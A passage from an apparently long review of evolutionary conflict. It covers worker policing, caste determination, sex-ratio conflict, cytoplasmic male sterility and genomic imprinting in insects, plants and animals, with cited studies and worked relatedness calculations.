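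### Whether policing pays by raising the colony's output

Workers that lay eggs may also make the whole colony less productive. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, point out that these workers may spend time laying and fighting for dominance when they could be foraging or rearing brood. Workers may also lay more male eggs than the colony can rear, or replace the queen's female eggs with their own. Policing could spread because it prevents these losses, however many males the queen has mated with.

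Visscher thinks the loss is probably too small to deter a worker from laying. It may still be large enough to favour policing. When all the workers share one father, a layer gains 0.25 in relatedness by replacing a brother with her own son, while a worker that replaces another worker's son with a brother gives up only 0.125. With more than two fathers, the policing worker gives up nothing.

The Cape honeybee suggests that this can matter in practice. Its workers can lay unfertilized eggs that develop into females who are near copies of the worker that laid them. On average, other workers are as closely related to these females as to the queen's daughters, so they gain no relatedness by eating the eggs, but they still eat them.

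Comparisons between species should help separate the two explanations. If relatedness matters most, workers should produce many males where queens mate once and few where queens mate with more than two males. Hammond and Keller used genetic data on 50 species of ants, bees and wasps, and allowed for the resemblance between closely related species. They found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that workers produced. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's sons, yet in 30 of those 43 the workers produced less than a tenth of the males.

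In 2006, Wenseleers and Ratnieks reached a different conclusion based on a survey of 109 species. Their abstract, which Ratnieks reproduces in his slides, reports two comparisons.

| Which males are more closely related to workers | Species where workers police | Average share of males that are workers' sons |
|---|---|---|
| Queen's sons | 7 of 7 | 0.14% (15 species) |
| Other workers' sons (for policing, also species with no difference) | 7 of 34 | 14% (75 species) |

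Both links remained highly significant when they allowed for shared ancestry. Their survey is the stronger test of relatedness because the queen's sons were more closely related to workers in only seven of Hammond and Keller's species, several of them honeybees.

But relatedness doesn't explain why queens produce about 86 per cent of males in species where workers are more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's. Queens may be partly responsible. In Wenseleers and Ratnieks's survey, queens policed workers in 30 of the 34 species where relatedness gave workers no reason to police each other. Hammond and Keller doubted that queens are generally in control, because they found that workers did not produce a larger share of the males in larger colonies. Olejarz and colleagues argue that a shortage of workers' sons in a genetic survey shows policing only if workers tried to have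 sons in the first place.

Evidence from single species is also mixed. Dijkstra and colleagues (2010), in *Worker policing in Acromyrmex echinatior*, concluded that relatedness was the most likely reason workers of a leafcutter ant destroy each other's eggs. The Saxon wasp once seemed to provide even better evidence for this explanation. Some of its queens mate once and others several times, and in a study of nine colonies published in 2000, Foster and Ratnieks reported that workers destroyed each other's eggs only where the queen had mated more than once.

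Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues (2011), in *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction*, repeated the study in Denmark and found no such link in 11 colonies with a queen. Workers had produced nearly 99 per cent of the males in the small cells of one colony, whose queen had mated with three males, and none in another, whose queen had mated once. The stage of the season and the type of cell explained the pattern better. The wasps' scents didn't reveal how many fathers a colony had, so workers may have been unable to adjust their behaviour to it. The study removes a piece of evidence for the role of relatedness, but relatedness may still have shaped how a species behaves on average.

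Egg destruction in the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus* is harder to explain by relatedness, because queens mate only once and workers should therefore favour one another's sons. Moore and Liebig (2010), in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, gave worker-laid eggs to colonies of different sizes. In colonies of 60 to 80 workers, a median of 90 per cent of the eggs survived for 24 hours, while in colonies of more than 1,000 workers the median was zero. Relatedness doesn't change as a colony grows, so it can't explain the difference.

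The result doesn't fit a simple efficiency explanation either. A small colony needs every worker to help it grow, so it has the most to lose from worker laying, and one would expect policing to be strictest there. Moore and Liebig suggest that the loss may be so great that workers in small colonies have no reason to lay, which makes policing unnecessary. By laying, a worker replaces a brother worth 0.25 with a son worth 0.5, so she gains the equivalent of one brother. If her son causes the colony to lose more than one further brother, or other young of the same value to her, she does better not to lay.

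Workers in small colonies may also be unable to tell worker-laid eggs from queen-laid ones. A young queen's eggs lack most of the chemicals that mark those of an established queen, so workers that ate unmarked eggs would destroy her brood. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* offers some support by showing that workers can learn to accept worker-laid eggs. In groups without a queen, 4 per cent of worker-laid eggs survived at the start. After nine weeks, 77 per cent survived in groups that had received worker-laid eggs, compared with 24 per cent in groups that had received queen-laid eggs.

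### How small an effect on output can decide the matter

Olejarz and colleagues modelled what happens when a rare gene makes workers police. Such a gene occurs in two kinds of colony. If an ordinary queen has mated with *n* males and one of them carried the gene, a fraction 1/*n* of the workers police. If the queen herself carries one copy, half of them do. Let *p* be the share of males that are the queen's sons and *r* the colony's output relative to a colony without policing, with subscripts for the fraction of workers that police. The gene spreads if

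½(*p*<sub>1/*n*</sub> + *p*<sub>1/2</sub>)*r*<sub>1/*n*</sub>*r*<sub>1/2</sub> > 2 − *r*<sub>1/2</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>1/*n*</sub>)*r*<sub>1/*n*</sub>.

If policing doesn't affect output, both values of *r* are 1 and the condition becomes *p*<sub>1/2</sub> > *p*<sub>1/*n*</sub>. The queen's share of the males rises with the number of policing workers, so the condition holds when *n* is greater than 2, in agreement with the relatedness arithmetic.

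When the queen carries the gene for policing, half of her sons inherit it but only a quarter of the workers' sons do, so policing adds copies of the gene. When one of her mates carried it instead, none of her sons have it but some of the workers' sons do, so policing removes copies. If a few policing workers can destroy nearly all worker-laid eggs, the loss almost cancels the gain, and a small change in output can decide whether the gene spreads.

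Suppose queens mate three times and produce 98 per cent of the males when a third of the workers police, and 99 per cent when half do. If policing lowers colony output by the same percentage in both cases, a loss of 0.17 per cent is enough to stop the policing gene from spreading. If the queens' shares were 60 and 80 per cent instead, it would take a loss of 3.6 per cent. Where queens mate once, a similarly small gain in output can favour policing. If the queen produces 98 per cent of the males when half the workers police and 99 per cent when all do, the gene spreads as long as policing raises output by more than about 0.17 per cent.

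Olejarz and colleagues conclude that the argument from relatedness isn't robust, because policing is bound to affect the colony's output. Policing takes time and destroys potential young, but it may also free cells for healthier eggs or discourage workers from laying. Reliable measurements of the overall effect are hard to find.

They also object that biologists have counted policing as evidence for relatedness in species whose queens mate several times, but only as a sign that efficiency matters in species whose queens mate once. This is a fair criticism of the claim that relatedness is a complete explanation, though the survey by Wenseleers and Ratnieks does show that policing is much more common where relatedness favours it.

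Relatedness has more influence if policing evolves gradually. Suppose queens mate ten times, workers produce all the males, and a gene makes workers police only a little. The queen's share of the males rises to 5 per cent in colonies where half the workers carry the gene and to 1 per cent where a tenth do. By the condition above, the gene can spread even if it lowers output by 1.6 per cent in the first and 0.3 per cent in the second. Very small effects on output are therefore decisive mainly when a single mutation makes policing highly effective.

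In honeybees, relatedness favours policing, and an increase in output would favour it too, so policing alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The two explanations would predict different behaviour if queens evolved to mate only once. Workers should then start to spare one another's eggs if relatedness is the only reason for policing, but keep eating them if policing raises output enough. Either way, a worker's own sons would be worth no less to her than they are now.

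## Comparing systems with and without the restriction

Parts that agree only on what to do may come into conflict again when a restriction weakens, while parts that share an objective should not. Biologists can therefore tell the two apart by comparing cases where the restriction is strong, weak or absent.

### Species with stricter and weaker policing

In *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared insect societies to test whether workers refrain from laying eggs because the brood they rear are close relatives, or because nestmates would destroy their eggs (policing). Fewer workers should lay where workers are more closely related if the first explanation is right, and where policing is more effective if the second is.

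The necessary data existed for only ten species: the honeybee and nine wasps, all with one queen per colony. Wenseleers and Ratnieks defined the effectiveness of policing by comparing the survival of worker-laid and queen-laid eggs. If a worker-laid egg is 2 per cent as likely to survive as a queen-laid egg, policing is 98 per cent effective. They calculated this from egg-removal trials, from the difference between workers' share of the male eggs and their share of the adult males, or from both. They used dissections to find how many workers were trying to reproduce, and counted a worker's ovaries as active if her largest egg cell was at least half the size of a mature egg.

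| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
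| Median wasp | 0.71 | 92.6% | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92.2% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

In colonies with a queen, fewer workers had active ovaries in species where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). More workers had active ovaries in species where workers were more closely related (a correlation of 0.82), the opposite of what would be expected if workers restrained themselves voluntarily. Wenseleers and Ratnieks attribute this to policing, which tends to be weaker where relatedness is high. Both patterns remained when they allowed for shared ancestry.

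Policing therefore seems not only to destroy eggs but also, over many generations, to lead workers to stop trying to reproduce. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) had already proposed this in a theoretical paper and called it acquiescence. In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers define it as complying with the group's norms under coercion, even when this is not an individual's first choice. In the terms used here, the workers agree on action but keep different objectives.

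In Frank's later model of policing, competing causes a loss. The workers' restraint fits this model because a worker that lays eggs does less work for the colony.

Bumblebee species also vary in how many of their males are workers' sons. In one study of *Bombus terrestris*, 13 per cent of the workers laid eggs while the queen was present, but she ate almost all the eggs, and workers' sons make up less than 5 per cent of the males. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* (Huth-Schwarz, León and colleagues, 2011) reports a figure of about 85 per cent for *B. wilmattae*, from southern Mexico and Guatemala. The study tested 115 males from five colonies, at least four of which still had a queen. Only about 4 per cent of the workers had sons that reached adulthood. Those few workers may have been destroying the others' eggs, but the study recorded only parentage,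 not behaviour. Most workers may therefore still be restricted even in a species where workers escape the queen's control.

None of these comparisons shows by itself that policing causes restraint. Policing might be more effective where few workers lay because there are fewer eggs to find. Wenseleers and Ratnieks ruled out another explanation, that workers in some species are less able to lay because they differ more from queens. The difference in body length between queens and workers was not significantly linked to laying.

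Colony size could also affect both policing and laying. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* (Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that ant species with larger colonies have workers with less capacity to reproduce, but its methods gave different results on which causes which. One analysis, of 44 species, suggested that larger colonies favour the loss of capacity and that the loss favours larger colonies. Another, of 124 species, found only the first effect. A comparison of ten wasp and bee species can't settle the direction of cause when even these larger ant analyses left it partly open.

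### What workers do when the queen dies

The last column of the table avoids many of these difficulties, because it compares each species with itself. When a colony loses its queen and can't replace her, policing stops. A month after researchers removed the queens from honeybee colonies, 36 per cent of the workers had active ovaries, about 500 times the share in colonies with a queen. In common wasps the share rose from 1 to 30 per cent. Once policing had stopped, fewer workers had active ovaries in species where workers were more closely related (a correlation of −0.79), as we would expect if workers restrained themselves voluntarily.

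Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate how many workers should lay if nobody polices. Suppose a colony has *e* workers that lay and *w* that work, and workers produce all the males. On a scale where a worker's own son counts as 1, a sister and another worker's son each count as *r*, the relatedness among workers. A worker that starts to lay replaces males worth *r* with sons worth 1, and she gets one share in *e* of this gain. She also stops working, so the colony loses a fraction 1/*w* of the new queens and males it would have reared, worth *r* each. Laying stops paying when (1 − *r*)/*e* = 2*r*/*w*, which gives the share of layers as

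*e*/(*e* + *w*) = (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

The formula predicts that 14 per cent of workers will lay if the queen has mated once, which makes *r*, the relatedness between workers, 0.75, and 54 per cent in a honeybee colony, where *r* is 0.3. Kinship alone would keep most wasp workers from laying, but only about half of honeybee workers. The predictions for the German wasp (37 per cent) and the common wasp (32 per cent) are close to the proportions found in colonies without a queen. This comparison is rough, because the formula assumes that the colony can still rear new queens, which a colony that has permanently lost its queen cannot do.

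A queen's death changes policing, but it also ends the supply of brothers, so some workers would need to start laying even if they all shared one goal. A few layers could supply all the eggs the colony can rear, but Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that workers in queenless colonies lay more than that and waste time fighting each other. The surplus is better evidence of different goals than the laying itself, because it makes sense only if each worker cares whose sons the colony rears.

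In the Norwegian and Saxon wasps, about as many workers have active ovaries with a queen as without one, although nestmates destroy most of the workers' eggs. The samples come from only seven to ten colonies of each kind, but they show no sign that policing deters these workers. In *Polistes chinensis*, the number of workers with active ovaries doesn't increase without a queen either, which is less surprising because policing is weak in that species.

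### Crosses that separate distorters from their suppressors

Biologists can see what a suppressed gene does without its suppressor by using crosses to separate the two. Suppose every fly in a population carries an X chromosome that destroys sperm with a Y, and a suppressor on another chromosome. One copy of the suppressor is enough to block the distortion, so males have equal numbers of sons and daughters. A biologist crosses these flies with a population that has neither gene, then mates the daughters with males from the second population. Half of the resulting males inherit the distorting X, and half of those don't inherit the suppressor, so a quarter of the males will father mostly daughters.

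Crosses between species of *Drosophila* have exposed hidden distorters of the sex ratio in this way. *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* describes two similar cases. The P element is a piece of DNA that inserts copies of itself elsewhere in the genome. Biologists first detected it in *D. melanogaster* in the 1970s because it disrupted the reproduction of flies whose mothers lacked it. American populations took less than 40 years to evolve a way to silence it.

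The other case concerns mitochondria, which plants usually inherit only through the seed. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen does not directly reduce the number of copies passed on, and more copies are passed on if the plant makes more seeds instead. Biologists rarely find this kind of male sterility in natural populations of the monkey flower *Mimulus guttatus*, but it appears when they cross the species with its relative *M. nasutus*.

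If a gene distorts inheritance again as soon as its suppressor is missing, the suppressor had blocked the gene without changing its objective. Biologists still have to show that the gene is passed on more often, because hybrids can be sterile merely because genes from two species work badly together. A cross that reveals no distorter is also weak evidence that the genes shared a goal, since ordinary alleles may have replaced a distorter after a suppressor removed its advantage.

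### Who decides which larvae become queens

A female bee larva can develop into a queen or a worker. She would usually do better as a queen, because she is more closely related to her own offspring than to a sister's. But a colony needs thousands of workers and very few queens. In honeybees, the adult workers control which larvae become queens. They raise queens on royal jelly in special large cells, and give larvae in ordinary cells too little food to become queens. Only about one female larva in 10,000 becomes a queen.

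Workers of *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, have no such control. They rear queens and workers in identical closed cells, which they stock with all the food in advance. Queens are no larger than workers, so a larva can become a queen on a worker's ration. *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models* (Ferreira, Alves and colleagues, 2024) reports that an average of 9.65 per cent of females became queens across 21 species. In honeybees and the stingless bees where workers control larval food, the average was 0.07 per cent. A *Melipona* colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and the workers kill or chase out most of the rest soon after they emerge.

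Ferreira and colleagues also calculated how this freedom affects the colony's growth. On their average figures, each worker stocks enough cells to produce about 0.045 new females a day, and 2.45 per cent of workers die each day. If every new female became a worker, the workforce would grow by 2.1 per cent a day. If a tenth became queens, it would grow by 1.6 per cent a day, a reduction of more than a fifth. If 45 per cent became queens, new workers would only replace those that died, and the colony would never grow large enough to split in two.

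A larva that is more likely to become a queen has a better chance of taking over a new colony, but she also reduces the number of new colonies and males that her relatives produce. Ferreira and colleagues predicted that these effects would balance when about 10 per cent of females became queens. In the eight species for which they had enough data, the average was 8.4 per cent. Earlier models, which underestimated the harm to the colony's growth, predicted 14 to 20 per cent.

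Relatedness can't explain the difference between the two groups of stingless bees, because nearly all of them have a single queen that mated once. In honeybees, where sisters are less closely related, larvae should be even keener to become queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers estimate that about half would become queens if they could choose. The tiny number of honeybee queens therefore doesn't show that the larvae share the colony's interests.

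The 21 *Melipona* species provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, since they probably inherited the arrangement from a common ancestor. Other stingless bees provide some of the missing evidence. In *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, workers build large cells for queens, but some larvae in ordinary cells become miniature queens. These miniature queens make up 0.58 per cent of females, compared with 0.12 per cent for regular queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers put miniatures at 86 per cent of the queens reared but only 22 per cent of those that head colonies. By these figures, a miniature queen has roughly a twentieth of a regular queen's chance of heading a colony, which helps to explain why so few larvae develop this way.

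In an experiment on the harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex rugosus*, researchers withheld trophic eggs, which never hatch and serve as food, from 22 colonies and supplied them to another 22. *Trophic eggs affect caste determination in the ant Pogonomyrmex rugosus* reports that 83 per cent of the larvae that reached the pupal stage became queens without these eggs, compared with 27 per cent with them. More larvae died without the eggs, but not enough to account for the difference. The experiment confirms that food can determine whether a larva becomes a queen. It doesn't show a conflict, because a larva's response to the missing eggs might also suit the colony.

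### Restrictions on cells and the complexity of bodies

Some organisms limit conflict among their cells by starting every generation from a single cell, setting aside the germline (the cells that will produce sperm and eggs) early in development, or both. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* sets its germline aside after only four cell divisions. The freshwater animal *Hydra* often does neither. It can form a new individual from a bud of many cells, and its adult stem cells produce both germline and body cells.

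If conflict among cells has held back the evolution of complex bodies, lineages with these safeguards should have more complex ones. In *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024) tested this on 129 lineages of animals, plants, fungi and algae, measuring complexity by the numbers of cells and cell types.

Lineages that set the germline aside early had more cell types for their size, but not more cells. This link disappeared when Howe and colleagues left out animals. Starting every generation from a single cell had no significant link with either measure. Howe and colleagues suggest that an occasional single-cell stage may be enough to limit conflict, so organisms like *Hydra* don't need one in every generation.

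The result for the germline is hard to interpret because so few lineages have evolved early separation of the germline. In the reconstruction by Howe and colleagues, it arose once in animals and once in a group of green algae, where no comparable increase in complexity followed. (They note that studies with more animal groups point to several origins in animals.) Statistical methods can allow for shared ancestry, but they can't add independent origins, so any other trait that arose in the same animals could produce the same correlation.

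Early separation could also have increased complexity without reducing conflict, because cells that no longer need the ability to produce sperm or eggs may be freer to specialize. Howe and colleagues say they can't easily distinguish this explanation from conflict reduction. Their study also measured the complexity of bodies, not the behaviour of cells, so it can't show whether a restriction changed how the cells would behave without it.

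### When parts lose the ability to defect

If conflict returns when a restriction ends, the parts had agreed only on how to act, without sharing a goal. If conflict does not return, the parts may have shared a goal all along, or they may have been restricted for so long that they can no longer act differently.

Many ant species have reached the second condition. Workers are completely sterile in 42 per cent of the 546 species that Turner and colleagues examined, can produce only males in 47 per cent, and can produce both sexes in the remaining 11 per cent. Yet workers have no offspring in a normal colony in 95 per cent of the species with data on actual reproduction, so in roughly half of ant species workers could reproduce but don't.

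Turner and colleagues also reconstructed the order of events. The workers of the earliest ants could probably mate and have young of both sexes, although this part of the reconstruction is very uncertain. They probably had no offspring while a queen was present. Their descendants usually lost the ability to reproduce in steps, first becoming less fertile than queens, then unable to mate, and finally sterile. Workers therefore seem to have refrained from reproducing before they lost the ability to do so.

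*Modeling evolutionary transitions in social insects* describes how part of this loss works in some ants. In a queen's developing egg, a protein called Vasa gathers at one end, where it marks the cells that will form the embryo's germline. In many worker eggs, Vasa is in the wrong place, so fewer of these eggs can develop into healthy sons. The same fault lets workers make fat-filled eggs that feed the colony, so selection could preserve the fault.

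Policing could encourage such losses by making working ovaries less useful. But honeybee workers can still use theirs when the queen dies, which may be why millions of years of policing have not left them sterile. Sterility may also be reversible. Turner and colleagues estimate that ants have evolved complete worker sterility about 17 times and lost it about 20 times. They inferred these counts from living species, and a few species wrongly recorded as sterile could inflate them. If the estimate is roughly right, though, selection has repeatedly restored workers' option to reproduce.

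Agreement between parts is more secure when they have lost the ability to compete than when policing restrains them. If policing breaks down in a honeybee colony, workers can start laying eggs within weeks, whereas sterile ants would first have to evolve working ovaries again.

Sterility can also bring the workers' interests closer together than policing does. If a queen has mated once, all her workers are full sisters, equally related on average to every new queen and male she produces. As long as they can't have sons of their own, any remaining option affects their inclusive fitness equally. Sterile workers with different fathers can still disagree, since each is more closely related to her full sisters than to her half-sisters. Even sterile full sisters have different interests from their mother, because she is equally related to her sons and daughters, while they are three times as closely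 related to their sisters as to their brothers.

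## Looking for the conflicts a restriction leaves open

A restriction can work perfectly and still leave the parts in conflict over choices it doesn't cover. A sterile worker ant can't have sons, for example, but she can still influence how many brothers and sisters her colony rears. Conflict can also survive because parts reach the next generation by different routes, genes act differently depending on which parent they came from, or some parts get around the restriction.

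### Sterile workers and the colony's sex ratio

An ant colony has to divide its food between new queens and males, the young that can reproduce. Suppose the workers are sterile and the colony's queen has mated once. The queen is equally related to her daughters and sons (1/2), but workers are more closely related to their sisters (3/4) than to their brothers (1/4), so workers might seem to do best by rearing only sisters.

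But males are worth more when they are rare, as in the earlier calculations for sex-ratio distorters. If a population rears *x* new queens for every male, a male is worth *x* times as much as a new queen. The geneticist R. A. Fisher set out this principle in 1930, and Trivers and Hare combined it with Hamilton's theory in *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects* (1976). The table multiplies relatedness to males by *x*, assuming that a new queen and a male take the same amount of food to rear.

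| New queens per male in the population | Daughter's value to the queen | Son's value to the queen | Sister's value to a worker | Brother's value to a worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When the ratio of new queens to males is 1:1, the queen gains nothing by changing it, but workers gain by rearing a sister instead of a brother. If workers control the ratio, it rises until *x*/4 = 3/4, which gives three new queens per male. At that ratio, the queen would do much better with more sons. If new queens are larger than males, the same ratios apply to the food given to each sex rather than to their numbers.

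Preventing workers from laying settles who produces the males, but it worsens this disagreement over how many to rear. Trivers and Hare show that if workers produced all the males, the queen and the workers that don't lay would both favour spending equally on the two sexes. A worker is only half as closely related to another worker's son as to a sister, but a male would be worth twice as much as a new queen because his worker daughters would also pass on his genes through their sons. The disagreement grows with the share of males the queen produces and is greatest when she produces them all.

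Species in which some queens mate once and others several times provide a good test. If *k* fathers have equal shares of the workers, a worker's average relatedness to a sister is 1/4 + 1/(2*k*), and workers favour a ratio of new queens to males of 1 + 2/*k*, which is 2:1 with two fathers and 1.2:1 with ten. Suppose the whole population rears 2.5 new queens per male. A brother is then worth 0.625 to any worker, while a sister is worth 0.75 if the queen mated once and 0.5 if she mated twice. Workers should therefore rear new queens if their queen mated once and males if she mated twice. The queen's own preference doesn't depend on how many mates she had.

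Sundstrom, Chapuisat and Keller (1996), in *Conditional manipulation of sex ratios by ant workers*, found that workers of the wood ant *Formica exsecta* killed male brood and reared more new queens when their own queen had mated once, but not when she had mated several times. Both kinds of queen favour the same sex ratio, so the difference is hard to explain unless the workers were acting on their own interests. The killing also wastes the resources the colony had already used to raise those males.

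The biologists E. O. Wilson and Martin Nowak deny that there is a conflict. They argue that colonies rear equal numbers of each sex so that no males go unmated, and spend more on new queens only because queens are larger. Bourke (2015), in *Sex investment ratios in eusocial Hymenoptera support inclusive fitness theory*, replies that selection doesn't minimize the number of unmated males. If a new queen takes twice as much food as a male, a mother gains by rearing extra males until there are two for every new queen, even if half the males never mate. Wilson and Nowak's hypothesis also doesn't explain why workers would respond to the number of males their queen has mated with.

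Workers don't always get the sex ratio they favor, though. Brown and Keller (2000), in *Colony sex ratios vary with queen number but not relatedness asymmetry*, found no effect of relatedness in the same species of wood ant. In the fungus-growing ant *Mycetosoritis hartmanni*, 14 nests contained 180 new queens and 374 males. *Life history, nest longevity, sex ratio, and nest architecture* calculates that, allowing for body weight, the nests had invested almost equally in the two sexes. Equal investment doesn't show that the queen and workers agree, since it would also result if the queen were winning the conflict.

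A queen and her workers disagree less about the sex ratio when she has mated with several males, and she can limit the workers' choices by laying fewer female eggs. But in *Sex allocation conflict in insect societies*, Helanterä and Ratnieks predict that the conflict will remain unresolved in many cases, because they expect both sides to manipulate the ratio even when this considerably harms the colony.

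Giving each side control over a different decision may only move the conflict elsewhere. *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* (Avila, Fromhage and Lehmann, 2019) models colonies that live for one season, in which the queen decides how many eggs are female and the workers decide which females become queens. In the model, the queen gets the sex ratio she favours, but the workers determine how large the colony grows, and the conflict leads them to start rearing new queens earlier.

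### Mitochondria that gain from male sterility

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have their own genes. If an embryo received mitochondria from both parents, the two lineages could compete inside its cells, and a lineage that multiplied faster could spread even if it harmed the organism. In most species only one parent, usually the mother, passes on mitochondria, which limits this competition.

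The biologists Laurence Hurst and W. D. Hamilton proposed that this is why there are two sexes. In their model, as Ågren and Patten describe it, a gene in the cell nucleus destroys the mitochondria its own cell would contribute. The gene can spread if it is linked to another that makes its carrier mate with the opposite type. Hurst and Hamilton also found that separate sexes occur only in organisms whose cells fuse when they mate, and not in those that exchange only nuclei, where the two sets of mitochondria never meet.

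Under this restriction, mitochondria are not passed on through pollen. Suppose a plant makes 100 seeds and its pollen fathers 100 seeds on other plants. A mitochondrial gene reaches the plant's own 100 seeds, and a given allele in the nucleus reaches half of all 200, which is also 100. Now suppose a mitochondrial mutation stops the plant from making pollen, and the saved resources produce ten more seeds. The mitochondrial gene then reaches 110 seeds, but the nuclear allele reaches only 55. Male sterility therefore benefits the mitochondrial gene if it increases the number of seeds at all, but it benefits the nuclear allele only if that number more than doubles.

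Biologists call this condition cytoplasmic male sterility. It favours nuclear genes called restorers, which make the plant produce pollen again. In the example, a successful restorer would reach about 100 seeds instead of 55. According to *Comparative genomic analysis of the compound Brassica napus Rf locus*, each form of male sterility has its own restorers, which generally work by reducing the output of the mitochondrial gene responsible.

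The conflict is visible in populations that contain both female plants and hermaphrodites. *Differentially Expressed Genes Shared by Two Distinct Cytoplasmic Male Sterility (CMS) Types* calls this the second most widespread breeding system in flowering plants, after one in which every plant is a hermaphrodite. According to *Silene, a versatile model system*, the mixture can last only if restorers reduce the fitness of the plants that carry them. Otherwise, restorers would spread to every plant and there would be no more females.

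A population without females may therefore still carry the sterilizing gene. *Cytonuclear Genetic Incompatibilities in Plant Speciation* explains that both this gene and its restorer can spread to every plant, so that all the plants look like ordinary hermaphrodites. Crosses can then reveal the sterility, as in the monkey flowers described earlier. *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past* reports a hidden case in *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant that geneticists use widely.

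There is much less evidence of this conflict in animals. *No evidence for strong cytonuclear conflict over sex allocation* lists only one clear case of mitochondria making males completely sterile, in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and it isn't known whether the mutation benefits the mitochondria. In a species with separate sexes, a sterile male can't make eggs with the resources he saves, so his mitochondria usually gain nothing. A hermaphroditic animal could, but the paper found no strong conflict in the hermaphroditic flatworm it studied.

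Each restorer gene counteracts one mitochondrial gene that causes male sterility, so a new sterilizing mutation may require a new restorer. If pollen also passed on mitochondria, the mitochondria would benefit from male reproduction, but mitochondrial lineages from different parents could then compete again.

### Genes that act according to the parent they came from

Fair meiosis gives an organism's two alleles equal shares of its own offspring, but it doesn't equalize their shares of its relatives' offspring. When two animals have the same mother but unrelated fathers, a gene copy that one of them inherited from the mother has a 1/2 chance of being in the other. A copy it inherited from its father is no more likely to be in the other than in a stranger.

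Most genes act the same way whichever parent they came from, so selection on them reflects the average of the two relatednesses, here 1/4. A few hundred genes in mammals and seed plants, called imprinted genes, are more active when they come from one parent than from the other, and often one copy is silent.

Let *r*<sub>m</sub> be an animal's relatedness to a relative through the gene copies from its mother, and *r*<sub>p</sub> through those from its father. If helping the relative reduces the animal's own number of offspring by *c* and increases the relative's by *b*, Hamilton's rule gives three different conditions.

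- A gene that is active only when it comes from the mother favours helping if *r*<sub>m</sub>*b* > *c*.
- A gene that is active only when it comes from the father favours helping if *r*<sub>p</sub>*b* > *c*.
- An unimprinted gene favours helping if ½(*r*<sub>m</sub> + *r*<sub>p</sub>)*b* > *c*.

If *r*<sub>m</sub> and *r*<sub>p</sub> are equal, as they are for full siblings in species where both sexes have two copies of each gene, the three conditions are the same. If they differ, selection on an imprinted gene and selection on an unimprinted gene favour different outcomes for any act whose *c*/*b* lies between the two genes' relatednesses. Suppose an animal can give up one offspring so that a half-sibling with the same mother has three more. Here *c*/*b* is 1/3, so selection on a maternally expressed gene favours helping (1/2 is more than 1/3) and selection on an unimprinted gene opposes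 it (1/4 is less).

The best amount of help can also differ between genes. If giving up *x* offspring lets the half-sibling have 4√*x* more, the best *x* for a gene with relatedness *r* is 4*r*². That is 1 for a maternally expressed gene, 0.25 for an unimprinted one and 0 for a paternally expressed one.

The biologist David Haig used this reasoning to explain imprinting in mammals. A gene that makes a fetus take more from its mother reduces the number of offspring she can have later. Those offspring may have a different father, so losing them limits the spread of a copy from the mother more than that of a copy from the father. In Haig's game-theoretic model, evolution leads to one copy being silent and the other active. Ågren and Patten judge that the evidence largely fits this theory. Population-genetic models confirm that imprinting can evolve when relatedness through the mother differs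 from relatedness through the father, but they rely on narrow assumptions, such as every female mating with two males.

Honeybee workers should have this conflict too, because a male bee has no father. The table shows the probability that each kind of male carries a given copy, in a colony where ten fathers each sired a tenth of the workers.

| Male | Copy from the worker's mother | Copy from the worker's father | Average |
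|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's own son | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Queen's son | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Another worker's son | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A gene copy that a worker inherits from her mother gains as much when she rears a brother as when she rears a son, whereas a copy from her father gains nothing from brothers. If a worker polices by eating another worker's egg, and the queen replaces it with her own, the mother's copy gains 0.25 and the father's loses 0.05. The restriction on workers' reproduction therefore benefits some genes of the workers that enforce it and harms others.

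Queller derived such relatednesses for many situations in social insects, including the sex ratio and the adoption of new queens. Bresnahan, Galbraith and colleagues (2023) looked for effects of imprinting in honeybee workers exposed to the queen's pheromone. The parental origin of a worker's genes affected how far her ovaries developed and how she responded to the queen. The researchers consider these results consistent with Haig's theory.

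This gap would disappear if genes carried no mark of the parent they came from, since selection on every gene would then depend on the average. Among siblings in species like mammals, it would also disappear if each mother had only one mate. Where neither condition holds, suppressors can still limit the harm, as in the model of an imprinted helping gene in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*.

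### Workers whose eggs pass for the queen's

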